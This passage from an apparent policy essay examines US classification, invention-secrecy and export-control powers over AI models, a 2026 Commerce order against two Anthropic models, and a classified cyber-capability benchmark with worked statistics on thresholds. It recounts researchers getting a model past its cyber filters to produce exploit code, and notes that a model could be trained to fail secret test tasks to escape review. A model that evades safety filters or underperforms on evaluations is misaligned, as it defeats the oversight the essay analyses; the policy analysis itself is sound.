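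Developers can't easily ask the government either. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether something in the open literature is classified or even accurate, because confirming it could do more damage than the original publication. An open developer who wants to know whether a model's answers are dangerous may need a formal arrangement with the Energy Department before anyone qualified can look at them. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process that small developers can use, which seems right however a court would rule on the rest of their argument. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool at all once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

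They cite no case in which a court or a Secretary of Energy has applied the Act to weights. Their argument gives a developer good reason to consult the department before releasing a model that answers detailed weapons questions. But it is too uncertain to support a general rule on open models, and it could cover only nuclear information.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has no such limit on subject matter, and it covers private inventors, but only if they apply for a patent, which requires describing the invention to the Patent and Trademark Office. If the government believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", it can impose a secrecy order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group that tracks government secrecy. The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until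 the government withdraws the order. The government renews most orders each year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the new orders, and the NSA sponsored two. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives an unofficial total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, which fits the trend.

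Most of these orders cover inventions that the government had some part in. "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in, made up 76 of the 674 new orders from fiscal 2020 to 2024, with none in fiscal 2024. Writing about the 2018 figures, the Federation of American Scientists called John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. It added that the government had not released its current criteria, so outsiders couldn't tell how far invention secrecy extended. An AI training method might qualify without outsiders knowing.

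A developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. AI companies can protect a method by keeping it to themselves, and a developer who plans to give a model away may have no use for a patent. Posting weights online requires no application, so no examiner reviews them for a possible order. Even an order on a training method might not stop the developer from releasing a model made with it, because weights generally don't reveal how the developer trained them.

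### Contracts and clearances

The government can also try to make the result its own, most surely by signing a contract before the work begins. Research that a company does for an agency is "produced for" the government, so Executive Order 13526 applies in full. Nuclear work is also subject to a stricter criminal rule. Under OpenJurist's *42 USC 2277*, present and former government employees, contractors and licensees commit a crime if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone meant to harm the country or had reason to expect harm.

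But a contract covers only the work it describes, so a company that sells the Army ordinary access to its chatbot hasn't made its next model government information. An agency could buy a finding after the fact, such as the hospital flaw, and classify what it now owns. The company's researchers would still know about the flaw, though, and the agency would have to rely on the terms of the sale to keep them quiet. Those terms wouldn't bind a rival who found the same flaw.

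If an engineer with a security clearance finds a software flaw using only her company's model, her clearance doesn't make the flaw classified. But if she has read a classified report on the same software, she may have to show that she didn't draw on it.

The government has more leverage over a company that wants federal business. But an open developer with no federal customers can decline to guard its weights, and the government would then have to find a statute that lets it compel the developer to do so.

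### Four results from a company without a contract

Each result in the table comes from a private company that used its own money and no government information.

| Result | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act | Can the government make it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design result | No, the company owns it | Yes, by written decision of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy | Only if the company seeks a patent | Yes |
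| Software-attack capability | No, though an agency can classify its own test of the model | No, except perhaps for flaws in nuclear weapons themselves | Only if the company seeks a patent on a technique | Generally no |
| Pathogen result | No, although weapons of mass destruction are on the order's list of subjects | No | Only if the company seeks a patent | No, without a patent application |
| Training algorithm | No | No | Only if the company seeks a patent | No, without a patent application |

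The pathogen row is the most worrying. A biological result could be as dangerous as a nuclear one and might be much easier for a small laboratory to act on. Yet the company that produced it could publish it without breaking any of these laws. Congress wrote the nuclear exception shortly after the atomic bomb but made no equivalent for biology.

Because of the gap, the government may hold a classified score for a model's software-attack capability while the developer is free to publish the model's weights. An official would need the developer's agreement, a new statute or an export control to prevent publication.

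## Using export controls where classification does not reach

Export controls avoid the ownership problem that stopped the government lawyer. The government can restrict exports of things it never owned or paid for, so a company that financed its own research may still need permission to share the result with foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power against two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The power is much weaker against developers who publish their weights, because American export rules mostly don't cover technology that anyone can get.

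### How an export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods, software and "technology". The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. BIS could therefore control a machine tool, the program that runs it and the instructions for building it.

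Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, each with a code called an Export Control Classification Number. "Classification" here means sorting items into categories, not making them secret. An exporter looks up the item, checks the destination and the customer, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications.

Suppose BIS listed the weights of the model that found the hospital flaw. If the control covered Ireland and Canada, the company would need a licence to copy the weights to a data centre in Ireland or to give them to a Canadian engineer in Ohio. The second requirement comes from the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A colleague with a green card could open the same file without a licence,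 since the rules don't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals.

BIS can also act without the list. It can send one company an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice of a new licence requirement. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

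### Why publishing the weights changes the result

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a page from the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, lists posting on a public website as one way to qualify.

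The hospital company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one engineer in Dublin, but not if anyone could already download them. This exclusion makes more sense as a limit on what the government may control than as a way to keep the weights from foreigners. A licence for something everybody has protects very little, and the Harvard Law Review essay connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

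The exclusion covers only *unclassified* technology, so classified weights that someone leaked onto the internet wouldn't qualify. Weights that a developer shares only with approved researchers who promise not to pass them on wouldn't qualify either. It is less clear whether a public download qualifies if its licence forbids certain uses, because the licence may restrict what people do with the weights without restricting whom they give them to.

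The exclusion also has exceptions for some encryption software and some files for making guns on 3D printers and similar machines. Commerce could try to add one for model weights, but it would face the free-speech arguments that courts heard about encryption code in the Bernstein and Junger cases.

It is less clear whether the first upload needs a licence, since the weights are still unpublished at that moment, and most of the government's power over open release depends on the answer. Under an older set of official questions and answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". On that reading, a developer can post weights without a licence. But the current section refers to technology that "has been made available", and a government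 lawyer could argue that this protects only weights already online, not the act of posting them.

### The 2025 diffusion rule

BIS first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI diffusion rule dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The rule took effect on 13 January (BIS 2025), though companies had until 15 May to comply.

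The new list entry, 4E091, did not cover weights freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. It also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. If the most advanced open model had taken six units of computation to train and the hospital company's closed model five, the company could have exported its weights without a licence under this entry. Each larger open release would have raised the threshold and exempted more closed models.

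This was a sensible way to avoid controlling what foreigners could already download, but computation is a crude measure of danger. A small model trained to attack software might be much better at it than a large general one, and the rule would not have covered it. The rule also let open developers publish a model that a closed competitor couldn't export, which raises a question of fairness as well as security.

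On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promised to rescind it formally later. When the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, BIS had not issued a formal notice and the text of the regulations was unchanged. More than a year later, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still described 4E091 as unenforced. American officials therefore had no working rule for model weights when they became alarmed about a particular model in June 2026.

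### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which had filters meant to block dangerous cyber work. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend their own systems. Both were closed, so no customer held the weights.

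Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

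At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

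Americans were still legally allowed to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including partners using Mythos for defence. A classification order could hardly have had a wider immediate effect, though nobody had declared anything secret.

Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it had exposed routine defensive work. Anthropic tested other models to show this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check much of it. If the result is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners, because Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer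 of open-weight models.

That doesn't settle whether the order was reasonable, because officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else a user could get from the model without its filters. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, which supports the order, cites a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models.

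The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under the full restriction. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On 30 June a further letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

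After the legal requirement ended, Anthropic restored Mythos only for a set of American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other previous users, including foreign partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request. The letter to one company had also made the June executive order's voluntary process for early government access look less voluntary to the others. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process.

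### The legal basis for the order

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. The letter became public when Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed it on 16 June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

The letter cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. But Lutnick did not explain why these two models needed controlling, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He did not say which military intelligence uses he meant, or how capable a model must be to prompt such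 a letter. The second power also fits the order poorly, since it concerns countries such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown calls that step unprecedented.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. The customer gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

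Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software. A rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed export rule leaves out finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the risk of distillation shouldn't make a chat count as a release of the model.

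Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's *answers* are controlled technology. Working instructions for a cyber weapon might well be information necessary to develop a controlled item. That would justify blocking foreigners from getting those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters couldn't be trusted, which the two sides disputed. The theory also doesn't fit the letter, which named the models and not their answers.

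Rozenshtein thinks the weights themselves fit export law best, because they are the actual technology. Controlling a closed model's weights would do little, since customers never receive them. It would mainly affect foreign staff, perhaps including the people needed to fix the problem. An open release gives the weights to every user, which is the kind of transfer export law was built to control, but once the weights are public, the exclusion for published information takes them out of the law.

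Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The order was lifted a week later, which left the government free to try the same legal theory on another company, whatever the outcome of the case.

### Where controls can still affect open weights

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where officials can find the few people or companies whose cooperation everyone else needs. For an open model, the most useful chokepoint is probably the developer before release.

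Until then, the weights are ordinary unpublished technology. BIS could require a licence before the developer shares them with a foreign employee, an overseas testing firm or a data centre abroad. Its power to forbid the upload as well depends on the unsettled point about first publication. Even a legally doubtful letter forbidding the upload might work for a while, because few developers would risk prison to test the department's reading of its regulations.

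But BIS would have to know about the model before its release. The June order's early testing is voluntary, and a developer who doesn't take part can post the weights without warning. The America First Policy Institute describes a similar gap for closed companies. The letter to Anthropic named two models but not their successors, so foreign staff could have kept using a more capable model that the company hadn't announced. The institute wants companies to tell the government about their most capable models as soon as they have them. It doesn't discuss open developers, but early notice from them would give BIS a chance to act before release.

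After a model's weights are released, the government could still try to restrict access through hosting companies. Many users can't run a large model themselves, so they rent computers from a cloud company or use a copy that the company runs. To control that service under the present rules, BIS would have to depart from its own opinions on remote access. The Remote Access Security Act might not help much. As Mayer Brown describes it, the bill covers remote access to items that are subject to the export regulations, and published weights are not. The bill could matter more for chips, since the most advanced ones are controlled and foreign customers often use them remotely.

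Other laws might fill part of the gap. Lawfare reports that there is talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". American sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia. But they have their own exclusion for "informational materials", and a lawyer for an open developer would surely argue that it covers a freely downloadable file. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

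Any of these measures would make a published model harder to use at scale, but none would remove the copies people already have. A foreign intelligence service with its own computers could still run the model without an American cloud company. Just Security argues that licensing before release would require developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, while doing little about misuse at home. Export controls restrict access by foreign persons, so they would not stop an American criminal from getting the model.

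American controls are also weak against foreign developers. In mid-June, around the time Anthropic shut off Fable, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. According to the National Law Review article, CAISI later judged it comparable overall to an American model about six months older. An "is informed" letter to an American company can delay foreigners' access to the best models, but for many purposes they can download a model that is a few months behind.

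China may restrict that supply itself. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on large models that meet certain thresholds, such as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a ranking among the world's top ten. The draft would leave some access through apps and online services unrestricted. The American position in June was nearly the reverse, as Commerce restricted online access but the regulations did not restrict published weights. The consultation runs until 15 November, and the final rules will have to settle how licensing applies to weights that anyone abroad can download.

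### Classification and export control compared

The comparison below assumes a private company with no government contract and a result that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

| | Classification | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Generally not the company, since the government doesn't own the result; cleared staff must still protect any government secrets they know | The company, if the item falls under the regulations; Americans and permanent residents may still receive it |
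| Speed | Immediate for the government's own information; a new statute for the rest | Immediate by letter, but too late for weights already published |
| Secrecy of the order | Officials mark the information, and may keep their reasons secret too | BIS can send the letter privately; the item itself need not be secret |
| Appeal | Holders can challenge a classification, and outsiders can request declassification | The company can apply for a licence or negotiate; a customer of Anthropic went to court |
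| Effect on open release | Would forbid it, if the law covered the weights | Can restrict sharing before release; power over the upload itself is disputed |

Export control was much faster than classification in June, partly because so few people had to agree. Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licences do, and that there was no such review for Anthropic's. Commerce also published nothing when it cut off the model, which had users around the world. Classifying private nuclear information, by contrast, requires a decision at the top of the Energy Department and a public notice.

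Acting that quickly may be justified when a model has just turned out to be dangerous, but it is harder to defend as the normal way of deciding who may use AI. Members of both parties questioned BIS's approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies were being made through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. If the government published a rule, it would at least have to state how capable a model must be before it may be restricted, which Anthropic's competitors could not learn from the June letter.

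## Setting and testing the capability threshold

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave agencies until 1 August to build a test of cyber ability, set a threshold for how capable a model must be before the government reviews it, and design a voluntary framework for the reviews. The White House says it completed the framework by the deadline, but it has published neither the framework nor the threshold. A developer who wants to know whether its next model will cross the threshold therefore has to ask the government.

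### What section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, like the hundred programs with planted flaws in the hospital example. The director of the NSA sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers.

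The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would stay below the threshold.

The voluntary framework lets a developer find out whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, the 30 days end when these partners get the model, not when the public does, as press reports often say. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

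The order also calls for agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get covered models where appropriate. A hospital running the flawed records program might well qualify as a partner, but the government has published no criteria. De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, estimated in August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had access. De Mooy worries that researchers and smaller firms will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list.

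The clause ruling out mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if a review ran past the thirtieth day.

Section 3 of the order classifies the benchmarking process but not any model. The order is less clear about whether the threshold is classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it is. The framework, which sets out how companies and the government deal with each other, is unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

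### The framework that few people have read

White House staff went over the finished framework with companies on 4 August. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with that meeting, so some details may be wrong.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the order. If the NSA has a benchmark and a threshold, it can classify a model by its score, without having to settle what "state of the art" means. Officials may be relying on the benchmark without having described it to the companies. In that case, the companies left the meeting knowing little more about the threshold than what was in the order.

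Under the review, the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log in detail who used it, and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would hinder a laboratory that uses unreleased models in its research. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. Testing a late version is more accurate, since further training can change what a model can do, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems found.

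Accounts differ on who saw the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also came to the August meeting, as did "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan's source counted only a handful of companies in the room. A month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. A few smaller companies therefore seem to have seen the framework, but three of the leading laboratories helped shape rules that many of their competitors can't read.

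Smaller laboratories fear that customers will come to prefer models the government has reviewed. Semafor reports a related worry in the industry that firms left out of the briefing won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Axios' sources expect companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, so firms far below the threshold probably don't need to know more. But a company that is catching up can't tell how close it is to the threshold, and may have to promise customers a release date anyway.

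Twenty-eight organisations from the left and the right asked the President on 9 September to publish the framework. In a letter led by two of the groups and posted by one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. That is still a large request if "standards" includes the pass mark.

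Companies have been using the process in the meantime. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the experience "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place, so outsiders can't count how many models the government has reviewed or how many it judged to be covered.

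The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it. It seems not to have been released in November or early December either. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar reports that the group wants an injunction to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records.

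By autumn the White House was publicly promoting a voluntary accord instead. Six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September, volunteering for internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of the announced dates concerns the June order's test or threshold.

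### A secret test with a public trigger

The government could keep every task in its benchmark secret and still tell developers what will trigger a review. De Mooy points out that American export rules have worked this way for decades. They specified key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A company could compare its product with the published figure and know whether it had obligations. De Mooy wants the government to do the same for AI by publishing the categories of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and an account of how the NSA director decides. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

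The comparison is good but not perfect. An engineer chooses the length of an encryption key and knows it before the product exists, whereas developers don't choose how good a model will be at breaking into computers and often find out only by testing it. They could use a published capability threshold to decide what to test for, but not to predict the results before training.

A limit on training computation would be more like the encryption rule, because a developer can calculate the amount in advance. American proposals have used 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But De Mooy accepts that computation is only a rough screen. Developers can stay just under the limit, better methods produce more capable models with the same computation, and cheap further training can make a finished model more dangerous, so the government would still have to test what a model can do.

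The risk of helping adversaries is a strong reason to keep the test tasks secret. Semafor's columnist made a similar argument about offensive cyber work. A list of the tasks might show foreign agencies which kinds of attack the NSA can carry out or fears most. It would also let a developer train a model on the answers, raising its score without making it better at hacking, or train it to fail the tasks and escape review.

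The reply is weaker when it comes to the pass mark. Suppose the NSA announced that any model that passes half the tasks in its benchmark would be covered. Without knowing the tasks, both foreign agencies and developers would learn almost nothing. To be useful, a public trigger has to describe the ability itself, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing a working attack without human help. Foreign intelligence services already know that a model with that ability is dangerous. The government could also publish practice tasks about as hard as the secret ones, so that developers could roughly estimate whether their models would be covered.

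If the trigger for review is public, some developers will aim to stay just below it. A secret threshold makes this harder, but it also lets officials secretly move the threshold when a particular company approaches it. I think the test should be secret and the description of what triggers review should be public, since the description reveals little and most of what needs protecting is in the test's tasks. Publishing the procedure would also help, and it contains no secrets about cyber attacks.

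### An invented example: 24 tasks out of 40

Even after the threshold is published, it can be unclear whether a particular model has crossed it. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks and the threshold is a 50% success rate. A model that tries each task once and passes 24 scores 60%, which seems comfortably above the threshold.

But the 40 tasks stand in for a much larger number that the NSA could have written, and the model might have done better or worse on a different 40. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for success rates, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of tasks, and z = 1.96 for the usual 95% level of confidence, the calculation is:

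- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.6 and n = 40, the centre is 0.591 and the half-width is 0.145, so the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. The model's true rate could be below 50%, so the result isn't clear evidence that it crosses the threshold. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks would pass 24 or more out of 40 about 13% of the time.

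The order doesn't mention measurement error, so the NSA needs a rule for scores whose interval includes 50%. If it covered only models whose whole interval is above 50%, a model would need 27 passes. If it covered every model whose interval extends above 50%, 14 passes would be enough. Our model is covered only under the second, more cautious rule. That rule makes sense if being covered means a voluntary, month-long review, but it is much harder to defend if being covered could lead to a worldwide shutdown like Anthropic's.

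A longer test would narrow the range, though slowly. The model in this table passes 60% every time:

| Tasks | Passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50.2% to 69% |
| 160 | 96 | 52% to 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

A benchmark needs about 100 tasks for a score of 60% to barely clear the threshold. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many. Good cyber tasks are probably expensive to write, and the NSA would have to replace any that leaked. The tasks also have to be of the right kind. Even 400 tasks would be a poor measure of a model's ability to break into a power station if they were all attacks on websites.

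A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each task five times and averaging the results reduces the effect of this variation. But the NSA shouldn't treat the 200 runs as 200 separate tasks, which would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 53% to 67% for the pass rate. If the model always passes the same 24 tasks and always fails the other 16, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on new tasks.

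If the NSA runs a test several times, it also has to decide what counts as a pass. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The 83% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try again without getting caught, and the 30% figure for one whose first failure would set off an alarm. The same model could fall on either side of the threshold depending on which figure the NSA used.

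The result also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time. Suppose testers let our model run its own code and work for longer, and it passes 30 of the 40 tasks. The interval moves up to about 60% to 86%, clearly above the threshold. The model hasn't changed, so the first test underestimated it. Adding tasks and runs to that test would not have revealed this, because the model would still have lacked the tools and time it needed.

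Low scores are harder to trust than high ones. Passing a fair task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools, and an attacker may have months to find them. Thirty days isn't long to look for a model's best performance. Testers should describe what they tried when they report a low score, and developers should expect a new test after any substantial change to the model or its tools.

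### Contesting a result from a secret test

If the developer of our model learns only that the model is covered, it can't tell whether the model passed 24 tasks or 39, so it doesn't know whether it has grounds to object. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" but doesn't specify how much detail they must share.

Without revealing any tasks, the NSA could disclose the number of tasks and passes, the number of attempts at each task, the tools and time allowed, the version of the model it tested, and its rule for borderline scores. With these figures, our developer could argue that a score of 24 out of 40 doesn't show that the model's true pass rate is above 50%. The developer could also object if the testers had switched off safeguards that customers can't switch off, although the NSA might fairly answer that attackers find ways around safeguards. De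 Mooy proposes that developers get a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security. De Mooy also suggests, as one possible outcome of a review, a limited delay while the government gathers more evidence, which would suit a borderline score.

Some disputes would be about the tasks. A scoring program might count a harmless crash as a successful attack, and nobody could show this from the total scores. The developer's employees with security clearances could inspect the disputed tasks in a secure room, but a small laboratory may have no cleared employees. The developer could also submit its own results on public tests. The NSA would have reason to be sceptical of these, because a developer that wants a low score has little incentive to draw out its model's full capabilities.

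An outside assessor would be more convincing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the NSA director would both set the standard and judge models against it. The order clearly has the director set the threshold, but it is less explicit about who judges each model. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

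This would be a clear improvement, since a centre could run the model on fresh tasks and check the scoring. But the centres named already work for the agencies building the benchmark, so they are more independent of the developers than of the government. They might be better at catching technical mistakes than at telling the NSA that its threshold is too high or too low. A second assessment would also take time, which matters to a company waiting to release a model.

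For now, a developer's main protection is that the scheme is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a weakness because major developers can decline to take part. A developer that distrusts the test can withhold its model from testing, but after June it has to consider whether Commerce would respond with another letter.

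## Applying the rule to open and closed developers

Developers who publish their weights don't face the secret test for now, because the White House left open models out of its framework in August 2026. Officials told companies at the time that this could change. Whether it should change depends on whether a secrecy rule for dangerous capabilities restricts openness, a question that most of the proposals for secrecy don't answer.

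A government can classify a single finding or its own test questions without stopping developers from publishing their models. But a rule that keeps a dangerous capability from the public also prevents the open release of any model that has it, even if the rule never mentions weights. This restriction may be justified, and with a high enough threshold it would affect very few models.

### Naming the weights or naming the capability

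A law could apply only to open weights, forbidding anyone to publish a model that passes the NSA's threshold. Under that law, a company could still sell an equally capable closed model to anyone. Alternatively, the law could apply to the capability, forbidding anyone to give unapproved users access to a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks without human help.

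A law that names only the capability has formal equality because the same wording and threshold apply to every developer. Practical equality, which is much harder to achieve, would also mean that obeying the law is about equally hard for open and closed developers.

A closed developer can obey the rule by limiting which customers get access. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which both considered about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold (2026) in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI said publicly that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, and it expected to release the model widely within weeks. Anthropic had chosen in April to restrict Mythos, giving it only to a limited group of technology companies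 under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*.

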